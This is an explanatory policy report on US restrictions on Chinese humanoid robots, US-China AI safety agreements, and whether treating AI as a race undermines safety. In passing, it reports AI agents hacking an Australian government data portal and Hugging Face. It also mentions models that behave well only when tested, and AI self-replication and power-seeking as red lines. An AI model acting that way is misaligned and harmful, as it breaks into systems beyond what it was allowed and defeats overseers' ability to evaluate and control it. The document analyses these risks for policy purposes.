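American officials began restricting foreign humanoid robots before many Americans had bought one. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which approves most electronic devices before they go on sale in the United States, stopped approving new models of mobile robots made abroad. The FCC (2026) added them to its Covered List, a register of communications equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Huawei's telecoms equipment has been on the list since March 2021.

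In 2025 a group of lawmakers urged the Pentagon to add Unitree to its list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. That September, the Commerce Department began investigating imports of robots and industrial machinery. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned executives at a private meeting that "robotic arms are coming", according to CNA's *US Commerce Secretary signals possible action on Chinese robots after review*. Supporters of restrictions worry about lost manufacturing, spying, remote takeover and military use.

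### Manufacturing capacity

Some American officials fear that subsidised Chinese companies will dominate the robot market before American ones are large enough to compete. The United States might then struggle to expand weapons production in a war, because factories that build missiles, aircraft and ships rely on automated machinery.

The Commerce Department found that the United States imports most types of robotics and industrial machinery and makes less of this equipment than it uses. *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that American factories made about $86 billion of this equipment in 2024, and that it supported about $7.1 trillion in shipments of manufactured goods.

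These figures show how much American industry needs automation, but they are weak evidence about humanoids. The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* reports that the investigation also covered machine tools, laser cutters and industrial ovens. The department also found unused capacity in American equipment factories, which suggests that price or demand explains part of the dependence. Such a broad category could lead Washington to repeat the mistake it made with machine tools in 1986. For humanoids, the clearest exposure is in the magnets, gears and screws inside the joints, which a country can lack even if it assembles its own robots.

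### Cameras and microphones

Humanoid robots need cameras or other sensors to navigate buildings, and many have microphones for spoken commands. Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence services, so American officials worry that a manufacturer could pass recordings to the Chinese government.

Robots can leak such data. In early 2026 a researcher gained access to camera feeds, microphone audio and floor plans from thousands of household robots, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* puts the reported total at up to 7,000. The incident is evidence of poor security, not of government spying, and a US-made robot with the same flaw would leak the same data.

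The evidence about Unitree is weaker. Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes* repeats a claim that the company's G1 humanoid does this. Many connected devices send data to their manufacturers, and the frequency doesn't show whether a robot is sending pictures or its battery level. But an owner who can't inspect the data has to trust the company about what it contains.

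### Remote takeover

An attacker who takes over a robot can move it as well as steal its data. In September 2025 security researchers disclosed flaws in the wireless software of Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and two of its four-legged models. The flaws let the researchers take full control of a robot, and an attack could spread from one robot to others nearby. Researchers had earlier found that a remote-access service on the Go1, an older four-legged model, could let an outsider control the robot over the internet. They said Unitree had installed the service without telling customers.

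Unitree said it shut down the Go1 service in March 2025. After the September disclosure, it said it had fixed most of the flaws and would soon send out the updates. Improve the News' *UniPwn flaw lets hackers take control of Unitree robots* (2025), a news digest, summarises opposing views of that response. Critics say the company left the flaws unfixed after researchers warned it in May, while defenders say it acted quickly.

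The flaws in Unitree's robots were serious, but careless programming could explain most of them, and they don't show that the company was working for Beijing. The better argument for restricting Chinese robots is that a manufacturer that can send its robots new software can misuse them without exploiting a flaw. Even if the company had secured the robots against everyone else, buyers would be relying on its ability to refuse an order from its government.

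### Military use

Armies already use four-legged robots. Chinese soldiers demonstrated rifle-carrying robot dogs during an exercise with Cambodia in 2024, and the Chinese military displayed larger "robot wolves" at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The US Air Force has used four-legged robots from the American company Ghost Robotics to patrol a base in Florida, and the US Army has tested one with a rifle mounted on it. In 2023, US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot that appeared to be Unitree's Go1.

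Military humanoids are at a much earlier stage. The American start-up Foundation has research contracts with the US armed services for its Phantom humanoid, and says it sent two to Ukraine for testing in early 2026. In China, UBTech won a 264-million-yuan contract in 2025 to supply humanoids for non-combat government work at border crossings with Vietnam, including guiding travellers. Writers in the Chinese military's official newspaper have discussed humanoid soldiers and warned that faulty ones could kill indiscriminately.

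In theory, a humanoid soldier could climb stairs, open doors and use equipment designed for people. But today's humanoids struggle with unfamiliar objects in shops and factories, which are much easier to work in than a battlefield. A four-legged robot can carry a camera or a weapon over rough ground without needing hands.

In 2022, Unitree, Boston Dynamics and four other robotics companies pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. The pledge can't stop a customer from adding a weapon after buying one. Despite the pledge, the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies on June 8, 2026. Dr. Web's *Unitree auf US-Militärliste* (2026), a German report, attributes the decision to Unitree's investors, who include Alibaba and Tencent, which are also on the list. If that was the main reason, the listing reflects Unitree's ownership more than any military use of its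 humanoids.

### American measures

The table shows the main American measures and their latest known status in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Bars the Pentagon from contracting with Unitree, and from buying its products indirectly from June 2027 | In force |
| FCC Covered List | Keeps new models of foreign-made mobile robots off the American market | In force, with exemptions |
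| Commerce Department investigation under Section 232 of US trade law | Lets the president impose tariffs or quotas on robots and machinery | Finished; no tariffs yet |
| Section 163 of the House defence bill | Would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to China, Russia or Iran | Passed the House in July; final text under negotiation in late November |
| American Security Robotics Act | Would bar federal agencies from buying or using ground robots from adversary countries | Introduced in March |
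| GUARD Act | Would start a review of Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots for the Covered List | House hearing in July |

The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List, so it doesn't stop American companies from trading with Unitree. A week before the listing, Nvidia said it planned to work with Unitree on robots for researchers, according to Prothom Alo's *US says BYD, Baidu, Alibaba and other tech giants are aiding China's military*. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing's Military* points out that the Chinese drone maker DJI remained popular with American consumers after the Pentagon listed it in 2022.

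The FCC's ban affects far more buyers. It applies to networked robots over 4.4 pounds that can move around and sense their surroundings, so it covers many robot vacuums and lawn mowers as well as humanoids. Shops may keep selling models that the FCC approved before July 28. The FCC says the ban doesn't affect federal agencies' purchases or use of robots, so restrictions on some of the most sensitive users depend on the Pentagon's list and on Congress.

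The ban names no country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says China is widely understood to be the target. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

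Few humanoids are likely to pass this test soon. Actuators cost so much that a company building robots in Texas with only imported actuators would usually exceed the 35% limit on foreign parts. The test doesn't cover where engineers designed the robot or wrote its software, so a Chinese company could pass by building its robot in an American factory from mostly American parts, even if it controlled the updates from China. The rule is therefore better suited to rebuilding American manufacturing than to preventing spying or remote takeover.

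The Pentagon can exempt a robot after considering its security risks and its maker's ownership and software. Applicants must apply by January 1, 2028 and set out plans for American hiring, factory space and investment. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists seven robot makers that had received exemptions by late October, most of them American and none Chinese.

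President Trump accepted the Commerce Department's findings on October 28 but ordered trade talks instead of tariffs. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) puts the deadline for officials to report back at about April 26, 2027. The proclamation also raises the possibility of a programme to encourage investment in American robot production. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) describes this as a possible shift towards explicit federal incentives. So far, the administration has done more to keep foreign robots out than to set a national strategy for producing American ones.

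Congress has focused on the government's own robots. Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears* reports that Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Chuck Schumer proposed the American Security Robotics Act, which would also stop agencies from paying for Chinese robots through contractors or grants. The House defence bill is narrower. It borrows from the GUARD Act but does not restrict ordinary commercial sales, according to VietTimes' *Hạ viện Mỹ thông qua dự luật cấm quân đội sử dụng*. Section 163 also covers only humanoids, although four-legged robots have more military uses today. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says disputes over spending and Iran make the defence bill's future uncertain.

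### Beijing's response and its own restrictions

When the Pentagon expanded its list in June, China's embassy in Washington accused it of "overstretching the concept of national security." In *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review*, Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times that Washington tends to shut out Chinese products once they become highly competitive. He predicted higher costs for American businesses and consumers.

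Chinese officials have acted on similar security concerns. In 2021 the Chinese military barred Tesla cars from its sites because of their cameras. Beijing's licensing of rare-earth magnets has also affected American humanoids, and Beijing can use it to hold back their production without banning them. Elon Musk said in April 2025 that Chinese officials wanted assurances that Tesla wouldn't use the magnets for military purposes, and that the company was explaining that they were for a humanoid robot.

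### The comparison with Huawei's 5G equipment

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomes the ban in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* because it came before foreign robots were as deeply embedded in homes and factories as foreign equipment had been in telecoms networks. This is the most convincing part of the comparison, because American phone companies installed Huawei's equipment before Washington acted, and removing it was expensive. Humanoids are still rare, so avoiding dependence now would be much cheaper.

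The dangers posed by telecoms equipment and humanoid robots are less alike. Telecoms equipment carries the calls and data of people who never chose the supplier, and a failure can cut off a whole area. A hacked humanoid mainly endangers the people and data in the building where it works. That would change if thousands of warehouses used the same model of robot and one company could update them all at once.

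Chinese humanoid robots also have fewer alternatives than Huawei's equipment did. Phone companies that gave up Huawei could buy comparable equipment from Ericsson in Sweden or Nokia in Finland. American humanoid makers have shipped very few robots, and the FCC's ban also covers new models made in allied countries unless the Pentagon exempts them.

Drones may be a closer precedent. Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, told a House subcommittee that China was using "the same PRC playbook" for robots that it had used for drones, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). Some of his members would gain from less Chinese competition. The precedent is imperfect because cheap civilian drones became important weapons in Ukraine with fairly small changes, while humanoids have yet to prove useful in combat.

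### The cost to American laboratories

Hürriyet Daily News' *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* reports that most humanoids sold in the United States come from abroad, particularly China. Researchers like Unitree's G1 because it is relatively cheap, although they need a more expensive version than the basic model to write their own software for it. A university that had to pay several times as much for an American robot might buy one instead of several, and so run fewer experiments and give fewer students practical experience. The United States could then protect its robot factories but slow its work on robot software, where it has a better chance of leading.

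The FCC's ban won't have its full effect immediately, because it leaves previously approved models on sale and allows software updates that fix security flaws until at least January 1, 2029. The ban will hurt American laboratories more when Unitree releases better robots that they can't buy but laboratories in China and Europe can. The American Security Robotics Act could affect universities sooner, since many depend on federal grants.

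Restrictions also burden manufacturers. The Vanguard USA reports that Intel recently needed a one-year FCC waiver to keep using and servicing certain automated vehicles in its American chip factories. Washington wants those factories to expand, so restrictions that make them harder to run would work against its own chip policy.

One possible compromise is in the American Security Robotics Act, which would still let the armed forces and law enforcement agencies study Chinese robots that can't exchange data with China, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026). Congress could let universities work with Chinese robots under the same condition. Keeping the robots offline would greatly reduce the risks of spying and remote takeover, though American manufacturers would still have to compete with Unitree's prices.

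## What the two governments have agreed about AI risk

The American and Chinese governments have discussed the dangers AI poses to both countries, even while restricting each other's access to chips and minerals. They have put two agreements in writing. In November 2024 they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they promised a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The evidence for a third agreement, on keeping humans involved in major military decisions, is a statement Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made after the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026.

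### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. White House and State Department officials represented the United States, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side.

Both governments called the meeting constructive but described their disagreements differently. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides announced no agreement, and the Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

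The presidents achieved more in Lima that November. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary included the same point. This commitment was new for China, but the United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022. The presidents also agreed to develop military AI prudently.

The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both militaries could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, and a president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning might have little real choice. No nuclear power lets a rival inspect its command software, so neither side can verify that the other is keeping the promise.

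### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) traces this phrase to Beijing and says the American account dealt mainly with economic ties.

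AI was a smaller part of the summit. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the meeting had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", but the clearest commitments came four months later.

### The September agreement

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20 to prepare for the next summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes economic and trade talks, then adds in its final sentence that the teams also discussed AI. Bessent gave AI more prominence, telling reporters that the meeting had focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

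After Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, the two governments published almost identical sentences on AI, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. The governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says "in November 2026".

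According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

The two leaders also describe the danger differently. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control. China's account of the talks, covered in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), says the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. In the sentence both governments published, they promise only to exchange views.

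In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said that either government should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. He also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release.

Sharing test methods would be a practical first step. American officials can already download and test China's open-weight models, but Chinese officials can't do the same with the best American ones. A shared method would let each government test its own companies' models and report the results in terms the other understood. Some details would have to stay secret, because a thorough test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon could also help an attacker.

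### What an incident channel would need

The channel's main purpose would be to keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what would happen if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion wasn't deliberate.

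A useful warning would have to identify the systems involved and explain how to block them. The government that received it would have to decide whether to believe it, since a state that had launched a cyberattack could falsely claim to have lost control of an AI agent.

The two governments haven't said what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

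In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made a more precise agreement: to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. AI incidents are harder to define in advance, and a government may not know about one in time. If criminals in a third country carried out an attack using a Chinese open-weight model on rented servers, the Chinese government might not learn of it until the US government called.

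Governments can also decline to use a channel during a crisis. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and that contacts remained limited after the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it.

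The two militaries are working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication. A working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, and discussed ways to exchange information promptly, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. The memorandum isn't specific to AI, but it could help if an AI system caused a military emergency.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, days after the US government issued its rule on rented chips. The next day Bessent, who was with Trump at the start of the meeting, gave CNBC the most specific account of what they had agreed about AI. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

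The Chinese accounts are more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). NDTV reports that the Chinese readout also included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, but they are general enough to apply to a chatbot or a power grid. Xi had said much the same in September. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but there is no published text for a Chinese commander to follow or a later American government to cite.

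The scope of the agreement is also unclear. A ban on AI making "any military decisions" without a person could cover a ship's automatic defences, which may have only seconds to shoot down a missile. A ban limited to "major military actions" would still allow most autonomous drones. Bessent later gave a third version, that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved", which a general could satisfy by approving an AI-written plan the night before.

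The two governments had defined human control differently before Shenzhen. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't always mean a person must approve each shot. In 2018 China told a UN meeting that its concern was with weapons that met several criteria, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China's definition excludes almost everything they are likely to build.

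Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He supports the two leaders' position but warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also thinks governments need to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or escalates a war.

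### The "minimum guardrails"

Some reports, such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), said that Trump and Xi had also agreed on basic safety rules at the summit, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump's remarks. According to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said that both leaders were interested in AI and thought it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what these would be, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions.

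The Chinese statements quoted by Rediff and summarised by NDTV contain no such agreement, and VOA doesn't report one from the American side. Trump seems to have been describing a shared attitude. That week he also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

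Russian President Vladimir Putin, who joined the two leaders for a three-way meeting, said that all three broadly agreed that security threats from AI need attention. He didn't announce any commitments either.

### Whether the November exchange took place

The Shenzhen meeting may have been the exchange the two governments promised. The Korea Times read the White House's September statement that way, and the leaders did discuss AI. But Bessent had led people to expect a more technical conversation about testing models, which is hard to fit into an hour that also covered trade, farming and Iran. No separate session between officials appears to have become public by early December, though one could have happened privately.

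| Commitment | Published by | Who runs it | Can it be verified? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments | No joint body | Not from outside | No known follow-up |
| AI dialogue (2026) | Both governments | Bessent and He set it up | Yes, if the meetings are announced | AI discussed in New York and Shenzhen |
| AI incident channel (2026) | Both governments | Not announced | Each side can check that the other answers, but not that it reports every incident | No known use |
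| Sharing of test methods (2026) | United States, as an expectation | Probably the dialogue | Partly, by repeating tests on open models | Nothing made public |
| Humans involved in major military actions (2026) | Neither, in writing; Bessent described it on television | Not announced | Not from outside | No known follow-up |

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as the main unresolved issues and mentions no planned agreement on AI. The leaders could still make the September agreement more useful by naming the offices that will answer messages sent through the channel and giving a few examples of incidents they must report.

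Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. But Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### China's plan for a world AI body

China also wants AI rules that involve many more countries. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the country hopes to base in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and said a shortage of chips was one of the obstacles to AI development.

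China's proposed organisation would help spread AI technology as well as coordinate rules. That appeals to developing countries that can't train large models themselves, and it would suit Chinese companies whose open-weight models those countries could adopt. It would also give China a leading role in an institution it had designed. The complaint about unequal access could still be valid even though China would benefit from the proposal.

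In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss it. Neither body can make binding rules. China supported the plan. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's proposed members, and its representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

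In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and each supported the other's. The Trump administration, by contrast, says it rejects attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. It can withdraw from direct talks with Beijing at any point, and doesn't need to negotiate with almost 200 governments to hold them.

A direct line makes sense for warnings about a runaway AI agent, because companies in the two countries build most of the leading models. But AI accidents can affect anyone, as the break-in at the Australian data portal shows, and the incident channel doesn't require either government to warn a third country. UN discussions could help fill that gap, though they would probably move too slowly for an emergency.

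### Talks between scientists

Some of the most detailed proposals have come from researchers, who have no authority to carry them out. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety has brought together Chinese and Western researchers, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

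At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the group agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- taking action to increase its own power or influence unduly
- substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
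- misleading its developers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The researchers recommended that governments require companies to register models above certain sizes or levels of ability. They also said developers should have to show that a model won't cross the red lines. These proposals are more specific than anything the two governments have agreed. Crossing the red line on cyberattacks would be a natural reason to use the incident channel.

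The list leaves difficult questions open. Developers already use AI to help write the code for newer models, so regulators would have to decide when this counts as a system improving itself. Tests might also fail to expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Even so, officials can draw on wording that scientists in both countries have already accepted.

Officials can also use such meetings to learn, without committing themselves, what the other side might accept. The meetings' influence is hard to trace. Researchers from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been discussing military AI for five years before Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement, but that doesn't prove the researchers' talks led to the statement.

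### Why Beijing ties the talks to chips

Chinese officials raised American technology restrictions in their first formal AI talks with the US, in Geneva. China has good reason to link the restrictions to AI safety. A safety agreement that slowed AI development while chip controls stayed in place could preserve the American lead. China also has leverage, because the US wants warnings and information that only China can provide.

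In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. American officials therefore have reason to fear that Beijing would suspend AI talks too whenever it wanted a concession on chips.

Washington tries to keep safety and competition separate so that safety talks don't become negotiations over export controls. Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He also said in the interview that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On that view, relaxing the chip controls to obtain a safety agreement would make the United States less safe. The Cold War offers some support for keeping the two separate, since Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc while Washington and Moscow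 negotiated the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.

The separation is less clear in practice. Bessent leads both the trade talks and the AI dialogue for the United States, and He Lifeng leads both for China. Bessent's department also helped write the November chip rule. When American officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, they raised a commercial complaint about the distillation of American models.

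Beijing has so far protested against the new chip rule but has not publicly demanded its withdrawal as a condition for AI talks. Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting and told Trump that they should manage disagreements constructively "to prevent conflicts from escalating". That approach may be harder to maintain if the trade truce ends on January 10, because Bessent and He would have to continue the AI dialogue while their governments imposed new restrictions on each other.

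## Does treating AI as a race make safety cooperation harder?

Supporters of American chip controls argue that a longer lead gives American developers time to make their systems safe. Critics reply that imposing the controls and calling AI development a race lead both countries to take more risks and trust each other less. Others think rivals can cooperate on narrow matters whatever they say about each other.

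### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a developer would give up to finish first. In the model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

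The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster worth 0 to everyone. If it works, it is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus the enmity to the other team. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the other team overtake it. The trailing team can draw level only by setting its safety below the leader's by the size of the lead, so its expected gain from winning is the leader's safety minus the lead. If it accepts defeat, its expected gain is the leader's safety multiplied by 1 minus the enmity. The leader can raise its safety until the two gains are equal:

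leader's safety − lead = leader's safety × (1 − enmity)

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The trailing team's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it loses (0.5 × 0.6) or wins by lowering its own safety to 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting corners.

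In the model, the leader's safety depends only on the ratio of its lead to enmity. If Washington doubled its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 with measures that also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. Much of the dispute over chip controls is about whether they increase the lead or enmity more.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when capabilities are random. The table shows the results when the largest possible difference in capability counts as much as giving up every precaution.

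| Teams | What they know about capabilities | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Nothing, even about their own | 50% | 0% |
| Two | Everything | 67% | 42% |
| Five | Nothing, even about their own | 80% | 60% |
| Five | Everything | 83% | 67% |

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know more about each other's progress run a more dangerous race, because a team that sees it is slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety would put it in front. Publishing estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models could therefore add to the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

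The paper lists some of its model's omissions: uncertain information, different levels of enmity between teams, and races that unfold step by step. The teams in the model also can't sign an agreement or check whether a rival is keeping one. Safety work only slows them down, though in practice some safety techniques also make an AI model more useful. In the model, a trailing team does no damage because it never finishes, but a badly controlled Chinese or American system could cause a disaster even if it came second.

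It is doubtful that the real race has a finish line. Two legal scholars writing in Lawfare argue that military AI has no fixed endpoint and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly to competitors. There is also no way to convert a seven-month lead into a number between 0 and 1. The model is useful for showing whether each factor makes a race safer or more dangerous, but not for measuring how safe the real race is.

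### Using a lead to buy time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American companies to slow down and use part of their lead to work on safety. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI has begun to speed up its own development, and he fears that it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, during a test in July 2026. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

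Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading developer would first admit outside evaluators who work alongside its staff, as some bank supervisors do, and check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic has committed to this on its own. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei doesn't propose to stop training, but he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

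Amodei argues that China limits how far this plan can go, because Chinese projects will overtake American companies if those companies slow down by more than their lead. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and better protection against smuggling, remote access and theft of model weights. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he believes such measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. In May 2026, Anthropic had similarly argued that democracies must lead and that their advantage in computing power gives them the means to do so.

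Amodei wants to gain a year or two, but the best Chinese models are only about six to eight months behind. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, American companies would use up their lead before gaining that much time.

Chinese developers might not keep up that pace, however, because they would have less to learn from and copy if American companies released fewer new models. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, they learn from American models' outputs, copy methods that others have proven, and buy training data after its price has fallen. The article estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

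The Institute for Progress calculates that having 16 times as much computing power should give American developers a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. By this estimate, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead. The ChinaTalk article concludes that the United States could regulate its developers without waiting for a deal with China.

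That conclusion is plausible for a modest slowdown, but the figures are uncertain. The institute estimated the effect of distillation partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and there is little evidence of that kind. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. If that holds, Chinese developers are already losing some of the help that an American slowdown would take away.

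A longer lead also won't mean more time for safety unless the leader decides to use it that way. In the racing model, the leader uses its whole lead for precautions because it gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, doubts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Washington would do the same. Several people there told Qian that the country should get further ahead first, but none could say how far would be enough.

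Qian thinks people who treat AI as a race keep finding new reasons to feel threatened. Some point to Chinese researchers going home, although 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Others point to China's plentiful electricity, which can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. The United States could lengthen its lead by automating AI research faster, which is the development that worries Amodei most.

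A very large lead could bring its own dangers. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) cites a warning by FP Analytics, *Foreign Policy* magazine's research arm, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. In the model's terms, the American lead would have raised Chinese enmity. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei hasn't shown how better models would turn into military domination without the factories, minerals and energy that armies also need.

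### Whether race talk creates the race

Researchers began warning about describing AI development as a race soon after China published its AI plan in 2017. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) thought that either talk of a race or an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has since called the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. American restrictions meant to win the race could create a security dilemma by convincing Chinese officials that they had to join it.

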